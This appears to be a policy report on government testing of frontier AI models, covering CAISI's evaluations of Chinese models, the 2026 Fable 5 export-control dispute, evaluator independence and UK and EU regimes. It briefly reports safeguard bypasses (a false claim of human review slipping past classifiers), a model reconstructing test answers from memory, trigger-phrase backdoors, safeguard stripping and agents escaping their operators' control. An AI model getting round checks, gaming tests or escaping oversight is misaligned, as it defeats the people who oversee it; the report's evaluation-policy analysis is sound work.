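Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. If it is four months behind the American frontier, it matches the frontier of April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If it is six or seven months behind, it matches that of January or February. The disagreement matters because it bears on whether anyone can now download a model as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release generally. Anthropic's own comparison, 12% against 14%, suggests that GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. Epoch's broader index may include skills at which GLM-5.3 is weaker.

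The evaluators may also disagree partly because they compare different groups of models. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch and the British institute compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons are nearly equivalent at present, but they would diverge if an American company published the weights of a frontier model. Estimates can also differ depending on whether evaluators date a model from its announcement, when only chosen partners have it, or from its general release.

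These estimates of the lag could all be too short if the models memorised their test material. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Switching off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the weights. But Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation may raise both sides' scores and leave the estimated lag roughly unchanged.

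### Objections to the comparisons

CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more to use depends on a comparison with one model, GPT-5-mini. Cybernews criticised CAISI for comparing the very large V3.1 with a relatively small American model. CAISI justified the choice in its report by saying that the two are in a similar performance class, which is fair, since buyers care about what the work costs and not how big the model is. But CAISI had considerable freedom in choosing the American model. By 2026 it was stating a rule that excludes American models that do significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini to compare with V4 Pro. The rule produced a result in DeepSeek's favour, but it doesn't help an office choose between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which is both better and more expensive.

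The choice matters for capability too. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so someone who needs to run a model on their own hardware can't use them. The only American model in the 2025 reports that they could have used is OpenAI's gpt-oss. In CAISI's December table, V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and Kimi K2 Thinking beats it on seven. Readers had to work out from the table that Chinese models were mostly ahead among those they could download. The headline that Chinese models lag was true of the frontier as a whole.

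Another complaint is that CAISI tests Chinese models in a form many people don't use. It runs the weights on its own servers rather than testing the developers' hosted services. For GLM-5.2, it checked this set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores, and it ran the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve. It also used Z.ai's recommended wording for the mathematics tests, because scores fell by 5–10% without it. These steps make the capability results fairly trustworthy.

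The results on safeguards are harder to interpret because CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' external filters on, but tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters. CAISI says people who host the model themselves would run it that way. That is correct, but Z.ai may filter requests on its own service, and CAISI warns that tests of the hosted versions could give different results. The comparison shows what users of the American products and people who host GLM-5.2 themselves each face, but it is much weaker evidence that American developers train their models more carefully.

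Some of the faults belong to open-weight models in general. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, whichever country it came from. CAISI treats its own figures as a lower bound on misuse because it tried only prompts and never altered the weights. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack, so the twelvefold gap of 2025 in vulnerability to hijacking applies to DeepSeek's models of that year, not to Chinese or open-weight models in general. American models also have faults that these reports don't cover. The Straits Times, citing a Reuters review of at least 20 studies of misbehaviour by Chinese-powered agents, notes that there was no evidence any of them had escaped their operators' control, as some agents at American companies have.

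The remaining concern is CAISI's motives. Its mission includes securing American dominance of international standards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first study as "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart for V4 Pro shows a widening gap between the US and China, whereas an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one.

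CAISI says in the V4 Pro report that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. Outsiders can't fully check this, because some of the tests are private. The findings are better evidence of impartiality, since an evaluator that wanted to flatter American companies would hardly have reported that V4 Pro was cheaper, that no known attack could hijack GLM-5.2, or that the lag in cyber ability was only four months, as short as the British figure and shorter than Epoch's. A short lag can also serve a political purpose, because it strengthens the case for restrictions. But CAISI's findings don't consistently support either aim.

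The mandate's influence is clearer in what CAISI measured. It scored models on how often they repeat the Chinese government's claims but published no similar score for any other government's claims. A reader in Brazil or India might want scores for other governments too. Lutnick also went well beyond the study when he concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", because a benchmark can't settle how far a country should depend on foreign suppliers.

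### Bans, bills and export controls

Several federal agencies, including NASA and the Navy, told their staff not to use DeepSeek in early 2025, months before CAISI published any findings. Their main concern was that DeepSeek's app sends whatever the user types to servers in China. An agency can ban the app for that reason without knowing how the model scores on a benchmark. If the agency instead runs the weights on its own isolated machines, that concern disappears, and CAISI's findings on hijacking and safeguards become relevant.

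Congress has tended to treat the two cases alike. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Members have also proposed procurement bills, including the China FIREWALL Act and the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025. Under the latter, a federal council would list AI systems from countries such as China and Russia, and agencies couldn't buy or use them except for purposes such as research and testing. The exceptions are necessary because evaluators have to run Chinese models to learn what attackers can do with them.

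CAISI's measurements don't support a ban on every model from one country, since a model released in June may lack the faults of one released the previous year. A better argument for such a ban is that tests can miss faults. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appears, and a benchmark would reveal this only if it happened to include the phrase. American models could have hidden faults too, but their developers are subject to American courts. For sensitive government work, where several domestic models are available, agencies lose little from a ban and avoid a risk that nobody can measure. The case for a ban is much weaker for a university laboratory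 studying proteins.

A ban is hard to enforce because an agency may buy an American product with a Chinese model inside it. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one, according to The Decoder. The House committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, and found that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing the origin. They compare this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace, although that equipment was easier to find because engineers could see it on a mast. One group of the committees' recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". A rule requiring suppliers to name the base model in anything they sell to the government would probably do more good than another list of forbidden companies.

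Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export control that restricts what American firms may sell to it. The listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.3, and it didn't stop Zhipu from building the model. An estimate of how far Chinese models lag American ones can't by itself show whether chip controls are working, because several things affect the lag. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. If so, part of the lag depends on how well American companies guard their services, and tighter chip controls wouldn't change that part. The extent of the copying is disputed. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubt the White House's claim that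 Moonshot built Kimi K3 in this way from Anthropic's Fable.

The same column argues that banning downloadable models would be futile and that governments should prepare for people using them without safeguards. The argument is persuasive for criminals, who won't obey a procurement rule. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. A ban can keep a model out of a ministry's own software, but the ministry's defenders still have to assume that attackers have it. The lag in cyber ability is the most useful number for them in CAISI's reports, because it gives a rough idea of how long they have between an American company showing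 that a new kind of attack is possible and anyone being able to download a model that does the same.

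## Acting on the findings and keeping the evaluator independent

CAISI can find that a model is dangerous, but it can't make anyone act on the finding. The developer decides whether to change or delay the model. The Commerce Department can restrict who gets it, and the White House can press the developer to restrict access. Officials decide whether the public sees the result.

### What can follow a test

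Government testing probably leads most often to private feedback to the developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers attacked the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations. They found that falsely claiming a person had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers entirely. Anthropic patched the weakness. The company alone decided to do so, and the decision was easy because a developer gains nothing from a broken filter. Feedback is less likely to work when the repair is expensive or the developer doesn't accept that anything is wrong.

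Sometimes testing leads to no visible action. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic. None of them found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Going ahead with the release seems reasonable given those results, though the American testers haven't published their own view of them.

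Restricting access requires legal power or a cooperative developer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, three days after their release. Amazon had warned the government after its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily, but he refused, arguing that a narrow bypass of the safeguards didn't justify withdrawal. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

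It is still unclear how far the danger itself drove the decision. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little, and the controls were largely a response to Amodei's refusal. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government hasn't published an assessment that would let anyone check it.

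A new classifier from Anthropic resolved the dispute. By the company's own account, it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". White House officials had at first told WIRED they wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible, but the government accepted much less. On 26 June, Commerce let roughly 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement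 if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before the government steps in. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score bypasses. It considers how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could find the method. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. A company shouldn't have the final say on its own product's score, but a shared scale would at least show where the company and the government disagree.

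A request from the White House was enough to make OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6 later that month, which the company hadn't planned to do. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. If that is accurate, he was treating a voluntary test as a condition of release.

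This is also the closest known case of the government delaying a general release. In the other documented cases, developers chose to delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August, apparently because of its own tests. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

The last possible outcome is a public report, the only one that lets outsiders act. If a hospital reads that a Chinese model is easy to hijack, it can choose another, whatever the developer does. For a foreign open-weight model, a report is also nearly the only response available. As far as outsiders could see, CAISI used to decide for itself when to publish, but the White House reportedly took over that decision in 2026.

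### CAISSI in late 2026

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay, benefits and office space, the budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. A director hired in April was dismissed within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

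The Associated Press states the budget and the departures as fact, but the evidence that the White House has taken control comes mostly from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. On 12 October, CNA carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The source for the move was a White House official. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help run the centre.

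In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The accounts come from people in different parts of the government and agree on the main point, so the shift is probably real. It is less certain that the shift is permanent or that anyone has put it in writing.

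One named source is Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June about the reported halt (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In the full letter, he praises the centre for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, so at least one senator had raised the matter more than a month earlier.

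The November story's opening claim that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. After the Journal's report in June, the centre published assessments of three Chinese models, the latest dated 17 September. In October and November it published the guidance on control incidents, the DualChem benchmark and the draft on measuring uplift. The halt may have been brief, or it may never have covered Chinese models.

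CAISSI has published its measurements of Chinese models, but it appears to have published no report on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, the American models that caused the most concern in 2026. It tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public has to rely on Anthropic for what it concluded. Anthropic may have reported this accurately, but a company will naturally choose the most flattering sentence to quote.

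### One government, several roles

In the Fable 5 dispute, one department, Commerce, had most of the conflicting roles. It promotes American AI abroad, controls exports and houses the evaluator. It barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models, its evaluators tested the fix, and it then lifted the controls. In the same weeks, the Pentagon was in court over its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The NSA, which decides which models count as covered, reportedly kept its own access to Mythos under a waiver, according to Lau and colleagues.

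These roles could bias an evaluation in either direction. Officials who want American companies to win have a reason to play down a fault, and officials in a dispute with a supplier have a reason to exaggerate one. These pressures apply to different companies, so they don't cancel out, and a buyer couldn't tell a biased report from a fair one. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's findings, but the critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that it could happen, and the present arrangement would make it hard to detect.

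The threat of punishment can also make the tests less informative. If the results of a voluntary test may later justify an export control, a developer's lawyers will advise it to hand over less, perhaps only the public version of a model. In 1974 Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by moving air-crash investigators out of the Transportation Department so that they could criticise its regulators freely. The federal car-safety agency combines testing with rule-making, but it publishes its crash-test data, so a manufacturer or a rival can dispute a result. CAISI is part of the department that can punish a developer, and it is not open about its results for American models.

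Some of the harm falls on customers and smaller developers. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued over the June controls because it had lost access to the models. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the August briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy by early September.

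Even people close to the administration have complained. Dean Ball, the main author of its AI Action Plan, said the approval requirements were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". He had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI, but he also knew the administration well.

### The case for closeness to the White House

According to the Associated Press, some people argue that being closer to the President could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved because coordination with Commerce was poor.

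Even an independent evaluator is of little use if decision-makers ignore it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the June executive order had already denied CAISI the central role in testing. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing.

The Fable 5 dispute is perhaps the best example in favour of having CAISI advise decision-makers. When Amazon's report reached the Treasury, somebody needed to find out quickly whether weaker models could do the same thing. CAISI's staff could probably have checked in a day or two. If they had been advising the officials who made the decision, the government might have avoided a suspension that lasted more than two weeks, or had a much better public reason for it.

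CAISSI can advise the White House without being managed by it. An agency's independence depends mostly on who can dismiss its director, who sets its budget and who can stop a report. The centre was weak on all three even before October. The money has not yet arrived either; the budget was still $10 million in November.

Accepting help from companies could also make the evaluator less independent. In June Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work with them, and "a significant compute allocation". An evaluator with 40 salaries to pay and no computing budget would find that hard to refuse, but it would then depend on a company it tests for the resources to carry out the tests.

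### Five remedies

The table compares five of the proposals for improving this arrangement. They differ in who decides, who pays for the work, who sees the result and what happens when time runs out. Where a proposal doesn't specify something, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| Remedy | Who decides | Who pays | Who sees the results | What happens at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal basis for the centre | The centre evaluates, and developers still decide on release | Congress, up to $100 million a year | The centre, the developer and whoever the final law names | No deadline, because testing stays voluntary |
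| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under rules from Commerce | The government | The NSA and the developer | The developer may release if the government is late |
| Federally funded research centres | The security agencies, on an outside assessment | The government | The assessors, the agencies and the developer | The order's 30-day limit would still apply |
| Accreditation clearinghouse | Accredited auditors, whom the clearinghouse assigns | Participating companies, through fees | The auditor, the developer and probably the clearinghouse | No fixed date |
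| White House Accord | Each company and its board | Each company | The company's staff, auditor and board committee | No penalty |

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a Commerce Secretary can rename it, change its purpose or close it. A draft bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would establish it in law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its present budget, but Congress would have to provide the money separately and could provide less.

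The draft would make the centre harder to abolish but not independent, because it would stay in Commerce, under the Secretary who also handles export controls. To prevent a repeat of 2026, the law would also need to protect the director from sudden dismissal and require the centre to publish its results within a fixed time after a model's release, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

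A stronger part of the draft, described in ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), would have independent verification organisations audit frontier developers under Commerce's oversight. The largest developers would face two audits a year and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI model development for three years, a provision that safety advocates and labour groups objected to.

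The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would test whether the models had serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so the bill covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409 does.

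The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, MeriTalk reports.

This rule on deadlines is probably the bill's best feature, because it stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. It also means a shortage of staff would let models through unexamined. If five developers each submitted a new or substantially changed model every two months, the NSA would get 30 a year, or 2.5 a month, and would have between two and five reviews under way at any time. That monthly rate is slightly higher than the roughly two evaluations a month that CAISI managed before May, and the NSA's reviews would have legal consequences.

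The duty to follow the NSA's recommendations is more worrying, because it would give force to bad findings as well as good ones. The NSA also uses frontier models and belongs to the Pentagon, which has tried to exclude one of their makers. A developer would need a way to appeal to someone outside the Pentagon. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is right about the clearances, at least for questions about weapons design, but capacity depends on money, and Congress could pay outside testers too.

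The federal government already funds non-profit research centres that do technical work for its agencies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In a Federation of American Scientists proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests that the Pentagon appoint some of them to assess frontier models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Adding an assessor would take time, which is a serious drawback under a 30-day limit.

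The proposal deals well with company influence but less well with government influence. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to clear a supplier the Secretary of Defense has called a security risk. Having the Energy Department or NIST commission the assessment would reduce that problem. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be useful whoever does the testing.

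The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes leaving audits to private firms, on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to be neutral experts. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the firms, collect fees from developers that choose to take part, and assign an auditor to each one.

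Assigning the auditor is the most valuable part of this scheme. An auditor chosen and paid by a developer knows that a harsh report may lose it next year's contract, and a developer can shop around for a lenient auditor. A common fund and neutral assignment make both problems less likely. But joining is optional, so a careless developer could stay out. Congress could fix that by making the fee compulsory, or federal buyers could refuse to buy from developers that haven't joined.

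*The White House Accord.* The accord of 29 September is the only one of the five already in operation. The one-page document has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISSI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

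The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models, including whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

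The dates improve on a pledge that had none, but they mostly concern setting up teams and meetings. A company could meet them all with a weak auditor and poor tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, and the reports go to the board, not the public.

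Anthropic and OpenAI have promised an arrangement that may prove stronger. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that in September Amodei proposed giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment. Evaluators who work inside a company all year can see models that it uses internally and never submits for a release review. But they would be there at the company's invitation, which it could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

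A good system would probably combine compulsory access for a fixed time, as in Gottheimer's bill, with assessors the developer doesn't choose and a centre with a legal duty to publish. None of this is likely to become law soon. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Until they succeed, the accord's deadlines are the only ones the companies have to meet. Outsiders can at least check whether each company names its auditor by the end of December and whether that auditor may publish its findings.

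## How other governments do this work

Almost every government that wants to use or test the most capable models has to get them from American companies. China is the main exception. Britain has built a strong testing institute and relied on companies to cooperate with it, while the European Union has passed a law that lets officials demand access. China tests chatbots before the public may use them, though mostly for things that American and British evaluators don't measure.

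### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists £66 million in annual funding, about eight times CAISI's, along with more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The autumn 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK that doesn't state how many years the money covers. The same Budget put £165 million into AI biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million in model credits and access, so the companies'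 contribution may nominally exceed the government's.

AISI pays less than private companies. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes other obstacles to hiring, including rigid promotion rules and security checks that can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long out of classified work. The institute has used special recruitment routes to hire faster.

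In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the move openly, unlike the White House's reported move to take closer control of CAISSI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation could change that. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also can't block a release. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. That is a fair complaint about British policy, but a security institute without legal powers was never likely to prevent those images.

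AISI publishes a good deal but chooses what to release. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on the models it is testing. The institute's first trends report, described in techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), combined results from over 30 models. AISI also publishes findings on individual American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

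On 1 December the UK's AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a commercial research company. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to design and build, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of tokens, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

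The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally limit help with attacks. But AISI considers the results a lower bound, because the models did original security research that it had not seen before. The result is also awkward for AISI, whose staff had expected the test to last much longer, because even a well-funded evaluator can't easily replace five months of work every time models outgrow a test.

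In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his parliamentary committee's request for a meeting, then proposed a date when members would be away.

### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI. This had not happened with a major model before, according to the Financial Times, as reported in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic did give comparable American organisations access.

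On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

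The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

It is unclear how consistently officials had applied that policy. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, which would fit the policy if American agencies had finished testing it first. Anthropic explained that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI had tested Mythos 5, which was also restricted to selected American organisations. Anthropic may have received the request before Politico learned of it, or been cautious after the export controls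 imposed in June.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the Telegraph's report of 11 October that Washington had withdrawn the request. Narayan had lobbied for the withdrawal, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The best evidence that access resumed is OpenAI's later confirmation that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. It is still unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

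The public record therefore shows that one model was withheld and that 17 days passed between the two newspaper reports. But a rule that American agencies go first could do much more damage if it returned. If a developer had a model ready on 1 October for release on 31 October, and American agencies took the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, AISI would get no time with the model before release. If both governments tested it at the same time, Washington would still have its 30 days. Washington's worry about its own systems would then be a reason to control where the British tests take place, for example by having AISI use the model on the developer's servers.

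Commentators disagree about the lesson for Britain. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can still do useful work without early access to new models, such as developing Inspect, its free evaluation software, which other national institutes already use. Burnham wants it to help write international standards. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises proposals before the next G20 meeting and offers AISI's expertise to other countries. That work depends less on American permission, but if AISI saw new models only after release, it would gradually know less about the systems its standards are meant to cover.

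### British defence contracts and the National Data Library

The best-known AI contracts at Britain's Ministry of Defence are with suppliers of data platforms and cloud computing. In September 2025 the ministry announced a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years, and in December it gave the company a contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Google Cloud won a £400 million contract for a secure cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the British government in 2025, but these mainly concerned public services, research and economic growth.

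Britain has had no public dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, possibly because it has bought fewer models directly from their developers. However, a model supplied through a platform can still carry its developer's usage limits, as happened at the Pentagon. The Ministry of Defence's rules, published in November 2024, require senior officers to take responsibility for how their organisations use AI.

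The National Data Library is meant to make public-sector data easier to find, link and use. The government has promised it more than £100 million. By early 2026 it consisted mainly of pilot projects and guidance on preparing datasets for AI. The fact sheet on the July reorganisation does not mention the library, although the department building it was being abolished.

A separate Health Data Research Service has up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Much of Britain's public data is about patients and taxpayers, so consent is likely to be a harder problem than the weapons secrets that worry reviewers in the Genesis Mission.

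### The European Union's AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

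Fines for developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk €600 million. Refusing the Commission access for an evaluation is itself an offence. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It must also test the model for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

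A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The office may evaluate a model only when the developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on subjects other than testing, so it will probably rely on outside experts for many evaluations.

The Commission's attempt to get access to Anthropic's Mythos shows how the power may help. In May, OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic had not yet done so with Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once enforcement began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

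The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the original Mythos. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. Anthropic had agreed to the access in principle in June, and there is no sign that the Commission used its new powers, though the timing suggests that they may have encouraged the company.

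The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so the Commission probably has no power to demand access to it. American export controls could also forbid a developer from granting access that European authorities demand.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. If an army buys a model that is also on general sale, the developer must still meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, but the Act doesn't govern the army's targeting system. Each member state sets its own rules for such systems, and the EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

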